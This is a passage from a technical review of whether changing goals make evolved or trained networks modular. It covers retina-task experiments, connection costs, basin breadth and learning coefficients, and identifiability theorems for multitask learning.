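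Their argument about generality is reasonable and counts against the broad version of the conjecture. The original result could still be sound, because Friedlander and colleagues showed that changing the mutation rule alone can determine whether modules appear.

*Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* had already tested two of the 2005 logic goals in a model of gene networks. The goals were "x differs from y, or z differs from w" and the same statement with "and", and they alternated every 50 generations. Modularity did not rise. However, average fitness never exceeded 75% correct on either goal, and a network could reach 75% without using its inputs, because the answer is yes for 12 of the 16 possible inputs under the "or" goal and no for 12 of them under the "and" goal. Since the populations never learned the tasks well, the experiment provides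 little evidence about how a successful population would be organised.

### Modules from connection costs

The team then turned to the experiments of Clune and colleagues, who had also used the eight-pixel retina. In each run, 1,000 networks evolved for 25,000 generations towards the fixed goal "L and R", and each condition had 50 runs. In one condition, selection depended only on correct answers. In the other, it also favoured networks with a shorter total connection length, but only 25% of the time.

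| | Correct answers only | Correct answers and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a perfect detector for each half | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, Clune and colleagues collected 50 networks of each kind that solved the original goal perfectly. They copied each one 1,000 times, switched the goal once, and counted the generations until a network solved the new goal.

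Three generations is about how long a network with separate detectors should take to adapt. As in the earlier retina example, such a network only has to change the last unit's threshold, and in this model a single mutation can do that. Each offspring has about a 2% chance of this mutation, so about 20 in a population of 1,000 should have it after one generation.

The comparison does not isolate modularity, though. The networks selected for low cost still faced that cost after the switch, and they also had fewer units and connections, so part of their speed may come from having fewer parameters to adjust.

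Clune and colleagues also searched for the best network at each combination of modularity and connection cost. They found perfect networks throughout the range, which helps explain why selection for correct answers alone does not produce modules. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, modularity rose as cost fell. Adding a connection cost also raised the modularity score, though by less, on a task with no natural halves (deciding whether any four pixels were on). So a high score under connection costs does not show that the modules match sub-problems. The left–right split in the retina networks is better evidence that they do.

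They also ran the retina task with switching goals and no connection cost. Fast switching made the networks about as modular as those with a cost and a fixed goal, and slow switching had a weaker effect. Combining the cost with switching goals gave the highest modularity. This independent result supports the effect of varying goals under mutation rules close to the originals, so the 2022 failure looks more like sensitivity to the set-up than evidence that the effect does not exist.

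### Networks tuned to one switch

The 2022 team found an objection to their own argument by comparing the two studies. The networks met the new goal only once in the 2013 adaptation test, but the same switch recurred many times in the replication. Some entangled networks happen to need even less change than a modular network for one particular switch, and selection can favour them only if that switch keeps recurring. The result would be a network tuned to alternate between "and" and "or", with no need for detectors.

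For example, the earlier network that only counts the objects in an image adapts to this switch as fast as the modular network. The two differ on a new goal such as "L but not R". The modular network that computes "and" only has to reverse the sign of the connection from R, but the counting network has to be rebuilt because it gives the same count for a lone left object as for a lone right object.

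There is evidence that repeated switching between goals can produce networks that adapt quickly without being modular. Parter and colleagues found this in populations that alternated between unrelated goals. In the main simulations of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, a host species benefited from differing from a parasite that imitated it, and both came to alternate between one pattern of activity across ten genes and its opposite. Without evolving modules, they reached a point where about 8% of mutations flipped the whole pattern at once. The places in the network where mutations had this effect kept changing.

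The team recognised that their replication might instead have failed because their algorithm could not find modular solutions at all. Recovery speed could distinguish the two explanations, because tuned networks should recover quickly from the familiar switch and slowly from an unfamiliar one, while networks that merely failed to become modular should have no special advantage on the familiar switch. Tuning also does not always win, since the networks in the 2013 fast-switching result faced the same two goals repeatedly and still became modular.

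### Goals that never repeat

The team responded by stopping the switches from repeating. In randomly sampled modularly varying goals (RMVG), every goal uses the same sub-problems, but the same goal almost never appears twice. A network cannot tune itself to a switch that does not recur, so the hope is that only modular networks will keep up. The team also considered that the search might not converge.

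The retina task cannot supply enough goals for this unless the objects also change, because there are only 16 ways to turn two yes-or-no answers into one, and only 10 of them depend on both answers. The team therefore proposed a task in which a network would see two handwritten digits, x and y, and compute a·x + b·y, where the multipliers a and b change during training. The network would not receive a and b as inputs, so it could learn about them only through its errors.

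The benefit of fast adaptation depends on how quickly the multipliers change. If they change much faster than the network can learn, its best answer under squared error is ax + by with a and b set to their averages. That goal is fixed, so the pressure to adapt disappears. If the multipliers change very slowly, fast adaptation saves little. An experiment on living cells suggests that a changing environment can also reward doing fairly well in every condition. *Adaptation is influenced by the complexity of environmental change during evolution* switched cells between a glucose medium containing an antifungal drug and a drug-free medium with other food. When the switches came at random, selection tended to favour generalists. Generalists cope with both conditions without changing, so their success gives no reason to expect modules that make change easy.

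RMVG also has to keep the shared sub-problems. The 2012 review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* reports that randomly varying goals did not produce modules in simulations by Kashtan and colleagues. The best early support for RMVG comes from Parter and colleagues, whose circuits usually beat their rivals on new combinations of familiar subgoals. But those circuits evolved under a small, carefully designed family of goals, so the result does not show that a large random supply of goals produces modules.

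### The test with handwritten digits

A reader of the team's proposals ran a small version of the digit experiment, training networks on pairs of digit images joined side by side for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). Some networks always had to output x + y. Others had to output a·x + b·y, with multipliers that changed until the last ten epochs, when both were 1. All the networks therefore had the same goal when the reader compared them.

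The reader measured modularity by replacing one of the two digits and recording how far the network's activations moved relative to their size. A network with separate parts for the two digits should change less, because the part for the unchanged digit should not react. The score was about 0.68 with the fixed goal, varying little over four runs, and about 0.55 with varying goals, over roughly four runs. The gap of about 20% is larger than the spread between runs, so varying the goals probably changed the networks.

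It is much less clear whether it made them more modular. Suppose a network has two separate halves of equal size, and replacing a digit gives one half a completely unrelated pattern of activity. That network scores 1, while an entangled network whose whole pattern changes this way scores about 1.41. But if units with constant activity account for four fifths of the entangled network's total squared activity, its score falls to about 0.63. A lower score can therefore come from units that don't respond to the input. The reader was also dissatisfied with the measure.

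The test had other weaknesses. The reported average excludes the one or two runs in which training with varying goals failed completely. The second-to-last layer had just two units, which may have encouraged the network to store one number for each digit. If both multipliers change at once, the two units could equally well store the sum and difference of those numbers. The test also did not measure how quickly the networks adapted to new multipliers, so it cannot show that faster adaptation caused the lower score.

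### Gradient descent since 2022

Later work has trained larger networks on several tasks without switching the goals, and found parts specialised for those tasks. The closest to the proposed experiment is *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026), which trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 units on five calculations at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). In one version the inputs were pairs of handwritten digits. The researchers then removed weights one at a time to see which calculations each affected, and scored how strongly the weights' importance concentrated on single calculations.

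Penalising the sum of the absolute connection strengths increased specialisation. Without this penalty, the median score at the end of training was between about 0.28 and 0.38 in the three blocks of weights leading into the hidden layers. With a strong penalty, the score in the last of these blocks rose from 0.52 to 0.88 between the 1,000th and 5,000th epochs. Penalising squared strengths gave weaker specialisation, as expected from the small linear example.

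These results support a role for sparsity, but not the claim that modular structure wins because it adapts faster. The network faced all five goals together, so it never had to adapt to a change. This is closer to the setup in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, where a single genotype must produce different patterns of gene activity under different conditions. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner contrast this with varying goals, which require genetic change after every switch. Shi and colleagues' score also uses the five known tasks to find the specialised weights, so it doesn't show whether a measure that ignores the tasks would divide the network in the same way.

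The pressure toward modules also came from a connection cost in reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards for its actions. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025), raising this cost produced separate modules for horizontal and vertical navigation, but raising it further eventually made performance collapse.

A result that Shi and colleagues attribute to Wu and colleagues (2026) is more relevant to speed. Networks that reused a trained network's modular pattern of connections, but with new weights, learned better, particularly when they had little spare capacity. This supports the claim that modular wiring makes learning easier. A test of the whole argument would also have to switch goals repeatedly, compare networks trained on fixed goals, a repeated pair and a large random set, and measure both their modularity and how long they take to adapt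 to goals they have never met.

### Large changes from small mutations

Wentworth suggested that modules protect a system, because many changes inside a module leave the rest working. In a comment on Wentworth's 2021 post, Charlie Steiner questioned whether this explains modules in biology. He thought selection on body plans might instead favour small mutations that cause large changes without automatically being harmful, such as one that adds a whole body segment. Modules would then survive because their simple interfaces let them keep working when evolution copies or moves them.

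In Steiner's rough formulation, protection means that fitness stays nearly flat when the genome changes a little. He had a different property in mind, that a large change in the environment should require only a small change in the genome. He added that biologists had probably written cleverer things on the subject.

Steiner's proposal fits the argument from adaptation speed better than the argument from protection. A network that can go from "and" to "or" with one mutation adapts quickly because it is very sensitive to that mutation. But sensitivity does not require modules either, since the host and parasite networks could invert their whole pattern with a single mutation and stayed non-modular. Steiner's reason favours modules only if the useful large changes copy, move or replace a part, and evolution needs many different changes of this kind. A population that only ever needs one large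 change can become tuned to it without modules.

### The version that survives

The premises hold together only under more conditions than the 2022 argument included. A defensible version of the conjecture is:

*If goals keep changing one part at a time, always along the same division, if the changes are too varied for a population to become tuned to particular ones, if slow adapters lose out, and if the search favours solutions with few connections, then evolution tends to produce a separate part for each thing that changes.*

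The condition about connections has the best experimental support, from Clune and colleagues' work on connection costs and Friedlander and colleagues' work on multiplying mutations. It may also explain most of the effect, since Clune and colleagues got matching modules with a goal that never changed. The main support for the condition about varied changes is the tuning objection and Parter and colleagues' circuits. No experiment described here combines all the conditions, so we can't put a number on "tends to."

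The argument that modular structure wins by adapting faster needs a different version for gradient descent, because a single network in training has no slower competitors. A sparsity penalty or parts that learn at different speeds could take the place of competition. Experiments with each have produced specialised parts, but they either did not switch goals or built in the gates that did the switching.

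## Modular structure without varying goals

Clune and colleagues' retina networks developed separate detectors under a goal that never changed, once selection also favoured less wiring. Finding modules in a system that has faced varying goals is therefore weak evidence for the matching conjecture until we rule out such other causes. Modules might also arise under a fixed goal because modular solutions are broad optima, whose performance barely drops when their parameters change slightly, and searches find broad optima more easily. Or they might arise because a system has a great many parameters.

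### The interface argument

Wentworth emphasised broad optima because a search has to be able to reach its solution. Natural selection can't find even a very fit design if every genome near it has low fitness, and gradient descent has the same difficulty. He then gave what he called hand-wavy arguments that broad optima should be modular.

One of them starts from the small interface between a module and the rest of the system. If a module has more parameters than its interface has dimensions, many parameter changes should affect only the module's internal workings. The rest of the system then receives the same signals and performance stays the same, so the optimum is broad. Wentworth repeated the argument in *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects*, as the intuition behind a project then under way.

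A module has to send the right signal for every input, so its parameters should be compared with the size of the interface multiplied by the number of inputs, not with the interface alone. The left detector in the retina task sends one number, but there are 16 possible images of the left half, so it has 16 requirements to meet. A detector with 50 parameters would still have at least 34 independent directions in which a small change leaves all 16 signals almost exactly the same.

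A commenter on *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* raised a more serious objection. If the whole network is one module, its insides can also change in many ways without changing its output. Another commenter added that two modules seem to leave less freedom than one, because the network then has to behave in a particular way at two places.

In the retina task, modules reduce the number of requirements because each part receives fewer distinct inputs. A network with no modules has up to 256 requirements, one for each image. In a modular network whose detectors output only yes or no, each of the two detectors has 16 requirements and the final part has four, one for each pair of signals, for a total of 36. This total doesn't depend on how many parameters the three parts contain.

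However, this count leaves out the connections between the parts, which must stay near zero. A connection from a left pixel to the right detector can affect the answer in a way that depends on both halves of the image. If the search can add such connections, they bring back many of the requirements that the modules removed.

When we include every connection, modularity adds no breadth in the two small linear networks that copy two numbers, so the objection is right in this case. Each network has eight connections, and the four entries of its overall matrix must be correct, which leaves four free directions in both the modular and the rotated network. The interface argument accounts for only two of the four in the modular network, one for each module, where one connection can grow while the other shrinks. The other two involve connections between the modules.

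Breadth doesn't explain why multiplicative mutations favoured the modular network, either. If every connection changes by a random amount of about 5%, the expected squared error is the same for both networks (0.01, when the inputs are independent and have an average square of 1).

Wentworth also suggested that a mutation in one module leaves the others working, so a system that can cope with losing a module would lose little. He considered this argument more questionable. In the retina task, for example, the answer to "L and R" depends on both detectors, so a network that loses either one fails on some images.

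### The determinant argument

Wentworth thought a calculation could rescue that argument. With two parameters, three numbers describe the shape of the loss near an optimum: the curvature a along the first parameter, the curvature b along the second, and an interaction term c, which measures how much changing one parameter alters the effect of changing the other. The determinant of the matrix of second derivatives is a·b − c². Wentworth used it as a measure of breadth, and since it shrinks as c grows, he concluded that optima are broadest when interactions, including those between modules, are small.

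The conclusion has the wrong sign. The area in which the loss stays within ε of its minimum is 2πε divided by the square root of the determinant, so a smaller determinant means a broader optimum. For example, if a = b = 2, the determinant is 4 with no interaction and 4 − 3.61 = 0.39 with c = 1.9. The interaction makes the area about 3.2 times as large because the two parameters can compensate for each other. The curvature rises to 3.9 in one diagonal direction but falls to 0.1 in the other.

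Lucius Bushnaq, who was about to join the 2022 team, pointed out the problem in a comment on the post. With a single parameter, the argument would imply that a more sharply curved peak is broader, which he called "exactly false". Wentworth conceded that he had quite plausibly made a sign error. He had pictured long, narrow peaks as having little volume, and suspected that the curvatures a and b were the wrong things to hold fixed.

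A possible repair from the discussion is to use the inverse matrix, whose determinant does grow with breadth. If the inverse's diagonal entries stay at ½ while its off-diagonal entry rises from 0 to 0.475, the area falls to about 31% of its original size. Interactions then make the optimum narrower, as Wentworth wanted.

The two versions give different results because the original fixes how quickly the loss rises when one parameter changes alone, while the repair fixes how far one parameter can move if the other adjusts to compensate. A modular and an entangled network that solve the same task can differ in either quantity, so the calculation doesn't establish which network is broader.

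The determinant also fails whenever some direction is completely flat, because it is then zero no matter how the network is organised. ReLU networks always have such directions, because rescaling their units leaves their behaviour unchanged.

### From breadth to degeneracy

The 2022 team next examined what makes directions flat in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, which covers networks trained to perfect loss. It defines a "feature" as the derivative of the output with respect to a parameter. For a network that computes Θ₀ + Θ₁x + Θ₂cos(x), the features are 1, x and cos(x). The second derivatives of the loss measure how much the features overlap on the training data. If there are fewer independent features than parameters, some directions are flat. For example, if the training data contain only two values of x, the three features can't be independent,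 and one combination of the parameters can change without changing the loss. A commenter objected that the derivation treats the output as a single number, and that the example is special because its output is linear in the parameters.

*Information Loss --> Basin flatness* attributes flat directions to networks discarding information that distinguishes one training input from another. This makes the interface argument more precise, because modules pass on small summaries and discard the rest. But a small summary need not match a sub-problem. The retina network that only counts objects passes one of three values to its final unit, whereas the modular network passes one of four pairs of signals, so the counting network's final unit has fewer requirements to meet.

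Second derivatives are also too crude to measure breadth. *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* recalls a time when many people used them to study how well neural networks generalise. In a comment below it, a reader argues that singular learning theory, Watanabe's mathematical theory of models with degenerate parameters, handles the problem properly. The losses w⁴ and w⁶ both have a second derivative of zero at their minimum, but w⁶ is broader. It stays below 0.0001 within about 0.22 of the minimum, compared with 0.1 for w⁴ and 0.01 for w².

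The theory measures breadth by the learning coefficient:

λ = lim (ε → 0) of ε × d/dε log V(ε)

V(ε) is the volume of the region of parameter space where the loss is within ε of its minimum. It shrinks roughly as ε^λ, so a lower λ means a broader optimum. For a loss of w², λ is ½; for w⁴ it is ¼, and for w⁶ it is ⅙. If every parameter either contributes a w² term or has no effect, λ is half the number of parameters that contribute.

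For a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all parameter settings and updates on each example, this measure leads to something close to a selection theorem. After n examples, most of the belief lies where the loss is within about 1/n of its minimum, and the volume of that region shrinks like n to the power −λ. A solution with one fewer parameter that matters gets about √n times as much weight, or 100 times as much after 10,000 examples. If entangled solutions are more common, as Friedlander and colleagues found in evolutionary simulations, they can still hold most of the weight for a long time. With 1,000 entangled regions for each modular one, a modular region with one fewer parameter that matters would match their combined weight only after about a million examples. Developers do not train networks this way, although the commenter says there is mathematical and empirical evidence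 that the theory's quantities matter in practice.

The missing premise is that modular solutions have the lower learning coefficient. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives what it calls a heuristic argument that modular networks are likely to be more degenerate, and bases a method of searching for modules on it. The premise fails for the two linear networks, which have the same learning coefficient. Both have eight connections and four free directions, so λ is 2 for each.

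Their paper adapts the theory to real networks, which rarely sit exactly at a minimum. It replaces the training loss with a "behavioural loss", the distance between a network's outputs and those of the original trained network. Two networks then count as equivalent only if their outputs are similar, not just their training losses. The paper also measures λ at a chosen loss scale instead of in the limit of zero loss. For example, the loss 0.01w² + w⁴ behaves like w⁴ at losses well above 0.0001 and like w² well below. Doubling the resulting λ gives the network's effective parameter count. How to choose the scale is an open problem.

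Bushnaq and colleagues identify three sources of degeneracy: linear dependence among a layer's activations, linear dependence among the gradients passed back to a layer, and ReLU units that switch on for exactly the same inputs. A group of k units that switch on together generally adds k² free directions. Four units that all switch on for different inputs have four free directions, which come from rescaling. Two pairs have eight, and four units that always switch on together have 16. This third source of degeneracy is therefore largest when the whole layer acts as a linear layer, and in a linear layer recoding can hide any modules.

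They also prove a link between degeneracy and sparse interactions. If a network loses effective parameters through dependent activations or synchronised units, it can be described so that at least as many pairs of variables in neighbouring layers do not interact. In a linear layer with D units, synchronisation accounts for D² − D missing interactions. Friedlander and colleagues found the same number of zeros in their two-matrix system when the required product had no zeros. Those networks were sparse but not modular, so degeneracy guarantees sparse interactions but not separate parts.

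The experimental evidence on breadth is thin. The 2022 team wrote that the prediction of broader modular solutions seemed to hold up in simple networks on the retina task, but they gave no figures and asked for replications. They proposed measuring breadth by changing the parameters slightly and recording how quickly the loss rises. The result of that test depends on how the weights are scaled. Two successive weights of 1 and 1 compute the same function as weights of 10 and 0.1, but the loss curves about 50 times as sharply for the second pair. A fair comparison would have to put the networks on a common scale first, or use a measure that rescaling does not affect, such as the learning coefficient.

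A reader of the team's work suggested noise as another possible cause of modularity. If modular solutions are broader, random disturbances throughout a network would favour them in every part of it and at every scale. The team had a related idea that organisms may have to discard information because they can't fit all the noise in their inputs, whereas developers often train networks until they fit the noise too. The team suggested adding random noise to digit images and their labels to see whether networks become sparser or more modular.

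### The number of parameters

Another hypothesis began with a reader's remark that training several small networks should be easier than training one large network, because the number of possible parameter settings grows exponentially with network size. If a task splits into independent parts, a search might therefore find a modular solution first.

Bushnaq replied that the search would still use the original loss function, which scores the network as a whole. If the answer depends on two modules and only one does well, the loss is high and the search may change the good module, just as gradient descent changed both of the consecutive weights when changing one would have been enough.

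One suggested way around this is for the loss to reward intermediate steps. The first eyes, for instance, only detected light and were already useful. But a loss that scores each part separately builds in the division into parts, so the number of parameters would no longer explain that division.

Bushnaq still thought that size could matter for a different reason. The number of interactions between parameters grows with the number of parameters, and a billion parameters form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs. He suggested that at some point a search may find good solutions only by setting many of the interactions to zero. If so, living things and modern networks with billions of parameters should be modular, and tiny networks like those of 2005 should not, which he said matches what we observe.

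The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three cases differ in much more than size. Researchers evolved the tiny networks and trained the modern ones by gradient descent, and living things must spend resources on their connections. It is also disputed whether modern networks are more modular than chance. The team proposed measuring the modularity of a simple network on a very narrow image task, and then of deeper and deeper networks on more complicated image tasks. A rise in modularity could then come from either the harder tasks or the larger networks. The test would also need random networks of each size for comparison, since the highest attainable Q tends to grow with size anyway. The team also wanted to measure networks before any training, to see how modular they already are.

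### Telling the causes apart

The obvious control is to train networks of the same size on a fixed goal, with the same wiring cost and training time. If they become equally modular, varying the goal does not increase modularity. The cause could then be breadth or size. If breadth is the cause, modular solutions should have lower learning coefficients than entangled solutions to the same goal. If size is the cause, modularity relative to random networks should rise with the number of parameters.

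Stopping the variation in goals helps test whether it produced the modules. If breadth or size produced them, they should remain once the goals stop changing. In Kashtan and colleagues' linear model, they disappear. Modules that persist are ambiguous evidence, though, since a system may have no reason to leave a solution that works.

The clearest test would keep the goals the same and change only their order. Goals of the form c₁·x + c₂·y would suit this, because each is also a combination of x + y and x − y. In one condition, each switch redraws either c₁ or c₂. In the other, it redraws the coefficient of either x + y or x − y. If c₁ and c₂ are drawn independently from the same normal distribution, both conditions present the same goals equally often in the long run. Explanations based on breadth, size or wiring costs don't depend on the order of the goals, so they predict the same parts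 in both conditions. The matching conjecture predicts parts for x and y in the first condition and for the sum and difference in the second. Parts for the sum and difference would be stronger evidence for the conjecture, because x and y are also the raw inputs and a wiring cost would favour parts for them in both conditions.

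## Theorems that recover hidden parts from varied tasks

A system selected on goals of the form c₁·x + c₂·y is scored on each whole goal, never on x or y separately. Machine-learning theorists study when such a system must still end up with x and y as its parts. They call hidden parts identifiable if the data or tasks determine them uniquely, up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. Identifiability theorems come closest to a version of the matching conjecture for nonlinear networks, although most come from work on learning many tasks rather than on evolution. Each needs a premise that rules out recodings like the 45-degree rotation, such as a limit on how many features each task uses, a limit on the size of the learner, or a cost on neural activity.

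### Tasks that use only a few factors

Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, consider a network that turns each input, such as an image, into a list of numbers called features. All tasks share these features, and each task has its own linear output layer. The theory assumes a true list of factors, such as an object's position, colour and shape. The learned features are disentangled if each is one true factor multiplied by a constant.

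Training on many tasks is not enough to make the learned features separate the true factors, because each output layer can undo any invertible linear mixture of those factors, as the rotated network's second layer undoes the rotation. Lachapelle and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many common training methods, including those for language models, determine the features up to a linear mixture.

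Their theorem removes the remaining freedom by restricting the output layers. Each task depends on only some of the factors, and the network must fit every task perfectly without using more features on it than the task has factors. Any network that manages this has disentangled features, provided the tasks meet two main conditions:

- For every factor, the tasks that do not use it must together use all the others.
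- Among tasks that use the same factors, the proportions must vary freely. If W is the list of a task's weights on those factors, and a is any fixed list of numbers that are not all zero, then W·a must be zero with probability zero.

The theorem also needs milder conditions, for instance that no factor is a fixed linear combination of the others.

Suppose there are three factors, x, y and w, and every task combines two of them in random proportions. No task isolates a factor, but the tasks still meet the coverage condition, because those that ignore x use both y and w, and the same holds for the other factors. Now suppose the network needed two features, p and q, to express x. A task that combines x and y is allowed only two features, so y would also have to be expressible in p and q, and so would w, by the same argument. But two features can't express three independent factors, so x must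 have its own feature, and so must y and w.

The argument fails if the proportions are fixed. If the only tasks are x + y, y + w and x + w, the network can use those three sums as its features. Each task then needs only one feature, which is fewer than the theorem allows, and none of the features is x, y or w. The same problem led the AI Safety Camp team to propose goals that never repeat, and the theorem's condition on proportions is an exact version of that proposal.

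With two factors, the coverage condition requires some tasks that use only x and some that use only y. Goals c₁·x + c₂·y that always use both don't meet this condition, which fits the earlier observation that x + y and x − y describe them equally well. A similar theorem might hold for these goals if each switch changed only one coefficient and the network had to alter as few output connections as possible each time.

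The theorem assumes infinitely many tasks, and its main version gives the learner the number of factors in each task (a variant needs only the average). Unlike many earlier results, it allows the factors to be correlated. To test it, Lachapelle and colleagues built tasks from images of simple 3D shapes and penalised the sum of the absolute output weights instead of counting them. For suitable penalty strengths, this recovered the factors even when they were strongly correlated. Penalising squared weights recovered a linear mixture of the factors, and unmixing it with a standard method that assumes independent factors worked much less well under strong correlation.

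Finding a suitable strength is hard because disentangled and mixed features can predict new data equally well, so testing those predictions doesn't help.

Disentangled features do improve performance when examples are scarce. In a simulation where only 5% of the features mattered for a task, a sparse output layer on disentangled features generalised better from very few examples than the alternatives did, but the difference disappeared with plenty of examples. Selection might therefore favour separate factors in a system that has to learn each new goal from little experience. However, the system would also need a bias towards sparse output layers, and the simulation compared ready-made features without showing that any process produces disentangled ones.

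### Tasks built from a teacher's modules

In *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) study what a student network learns when it is trained to match the outputs of a teacher network with hidden parts. The teacher has one hidden layer. Its first-layer weights are a weighted sum of several fixed tables of weights, called modules, and each task has a code listing how much of each module to use. For example, one task might use all of module 1 and half of module 2. The output layer is the same for every task.

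The student has the same form but is trained only on inputs and the teacher's outputs. It has to learn its own modules and a code for each task. A network whose weights come from another function in this way is called a hypernetwork.

The difficult cases are combinations that the student has never seen. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) explains why they need a separate argument. If a network is right on a training input, it is also right when the same input appears in a test, but a new combination is not the same as any training input. Schug and colleagues prove that a student that perfectly matches the teacher on the training tasks can match it on every combination of modules, under these main conditions:

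- Every module appears in at least one training task.
- The modules do not split into groups that never appear together.
- The student has exactly as many modules and hidden units as the teacher.

Suppose the teacher has six modules and each training task combines two of them. Training on five of the 15 possible pairs (1 with 2, 2 with 3, and so on up to 5 with 6) satisfies the conditions. With unlimited data for each task, three randomly weighted tasks from each of the five pairs, 15 in total, are enough to determine the student's behaviour on all 63 combinations of the six modules. Training only on 1 with 2, 3 with 4 and 5 with 6 is not enough, although every module appears.

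A smaller case shows how training on one module at a time can fail. The teacher has four inputs, two ReLU hidden units and two modules, and its output is the sum of the two units. Under module 1 the units read x₁ and x₃, and under module 2 they read x₂ and x₄. A student trained on each module separately may learn module 2 with the units swapped, so that they read x₄ and x₂. The swap doesn't change the sum when only one module is active. For the input (1, −1, −1, 1), both networks output 1 under each module. But with both modules active, the teacher's units receive 1 − 1 = 0 and −1 + 1 = 0, so its output is 0. The student's units receive 1 + 1 = 2 and −1 − 1 = −2, so its output is 2. A training task that used both modules would have revealed this difference.

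A student with spare units can fail on new combinations of modules even if the training tasks are well chosen. Suppose the teacher has one hidden unit and three modules, which read x₁, x₂ and x₃, and the training tasks combine module 1 with 2 or module 2 with 3. A student could have one unit that reads x₁ and x₂, a second that reads x₂ and x₃, and a third that reads x₂ and is subtracted from the output. On each training task, one of the first two units reads only x₂, so the third unit cancels it and the student matches the teacher exactly. On the new combination of modules 1 and 3, with x₁ = 1 and x₃ = −1, the teacher outputs 0 and the student outputs 1.

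In the experiments, training worked under looser conditions than the theorem requires. Students slightly larger than the teacher learned better. When tasks switched modules fully on or off, recovery got noticeably worse once the student had more than eight times the teacher's hidden units and twice its modules. When the codes varied continuously, extra size did no harm. Still, the theorem doesn't cover the oversized networks that the AI Safety Camp team cared about.

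The limit on size and the nonlinear step together force the student's hidden units to match the teacher's, up to order and sign. But the student's modules can still be mixtures of the teacher's. If the teacher has two modules, a student whose modules are their sum and difference can do every task, just as x + y and x − y can express every goal in x and y. So a student can generalise perfectly to new combinations without any module that matches one of the teacher's. Despite the paper's title, the theorem therefore establishes less than the matching conjecture requires.

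Sparsity could supply the rest if the student's code for each task also had to use no more modules than the teacher's. The argument about x, y and w would then apply to the modules. The five pairs in the example would not be varied enough, because module 1 appears only with module 2, so the student could replace module 1 with any mixture of the two. Adding the pair of modules 6 and 1 would fix this.

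Schug and colleagues also tested students on less idealised tasks, with several layers of generated weights and limited data. Hypernetworks handled new combinations of modules, provided every module had appeared in training. ANIL and MAML, two common methods without separate modules, did not. The hypernetworks also failed when each training task used just one module, as the theorem predicts, and they did worse on tasks that combined more modules than the training tasks had.

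These results are mixed evidence for the conjecture. Varied tasks with modular structure were enough for students that already had slots for modules to generalise. Students without such slots did not generalise from the same tasks, which suggests that this kind of variation does not produce a modular solution by itself, though the tests measured only performance on new tasks, not whether those networks had parts inside. The paper gives no guarantee that gradient-based learning reaches the modular solution even when it is a global optimum, and it notes that modular architectures often collapse into monolithic solutions.

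### Variables that range independently

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) studies a linear network with a fixed goal, which is to store several variables in its hidden units so that a linear readout can recover them exactly. The units' activity can't be negative, because they represent neurons with firing rates, and the network minimises an energy made up of the average squared activity and a penalty on squared weights. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues ask when each unit of the lowest-energy network depends on just one variable.

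In an ordinary linear network, the modular solution and its rotations have the same sum of squared weights. Requiring non-negative activity breaks the tie, because each unit then needs a constant added that is just large enough to keep its activity from going below zero. Suppose the variables s₁ and s₂ take the values (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often. A modular unit that stores s₁ needs a constant of 1, so its activity is 0 or 2 and its mean squared activity is 2. A rotated unit that stores (s₁ − s₂)/√2 has a minimum of −√2, so it needs a constant of √2. Its activity is then 0, √2, √2 or 2√2, and its mean squared activity is 3.

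If instead only one variable is nonzero at a time, so the values are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the order reverses.

| Values of (s₁, s₂) | Average squared activity, modular network | Average squared activity, rotated network |
|---|---|---|
| Corners of a square: (±1, ±1) | 4 | 6 |
| Corners of a diamond: (±1, 0), (0, ±1) | 3 | 2 |

On the square, s₁ and s₂ can both be at their lowest at once, so a unit that mixes them needs a large constant. On the diamond this never happens, so mixing them incurs a smaller penalty. Dorrell and colleagues prove an exact condition for modularity on any dataset, which depends on the variables' extreme values and correlations. It implies that the network with the lowest penalty is modular whenever every combination of extreme values occurs, even if the variables are strongly correlated. For example, if s₁ and s₂ are equal 90% of the time but all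 four corners of the square occur, the modular network's penalty is still 4 and the rotated one's is still 6.

So a network that tracks temperature and terrain should store them separately if its inputs sometimes include cold plains and warm mountains, even though mountains are usually colder. However, the proof assumes that the network recovers the variables perfectly. A network that can trade some accuracy for lower energy use ignores very rare combinations.

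The diamond is a difficult case for the matching conjecture. The goal is still to report s₁ and s₂, but the network that uses the least energy has separate units for their sum and their difference. This follows from the theorem, because rotating the variables leaves the energy use unchanged and turns the diamond into a square. The network's parts therefore match the variables that range independently in the inputs, which need not be the variables in the goal.

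The same qualitative pattern appeared in nonlinear networks. In one test, the network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to report the pixel's region and its position within that region. When the two answers were independent, the hidden layer separated them, but only when activity and energy were constrained. Removing the corner combinations from the training data caused much more mixing than adding a similar amount of correlation while keeping the corners.

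Another simulation shows a risk in testing the conjecture on a trained network. A recurrent network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each unit followed just one of them. When an analysis left out one object, the units that followed it appeared to respond to a mixture of the other two. A researcher with an incomplete list of sub-problems could make the same mistake and conclude that a modular system is entangled.

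### The theorems and the conjecture

The conjecture in the table is the version that survived the objections to the argument from adaptation speed.

| | Matching conjecture | Lachapelle and colleagues | Schug and colleagues | Dorrell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | The goal, over time | Tasks, learned together | Tasks, learned together | Inputs, with a fixed goal |
| Condition on the variation | One part changes at a time, with too many different changes to become tuned to | Tasks without a given factor cover all the others, in freely varying proportions | Every module appears, and no group of modules stays separate | It is enough that all combinations of extreme values occur |
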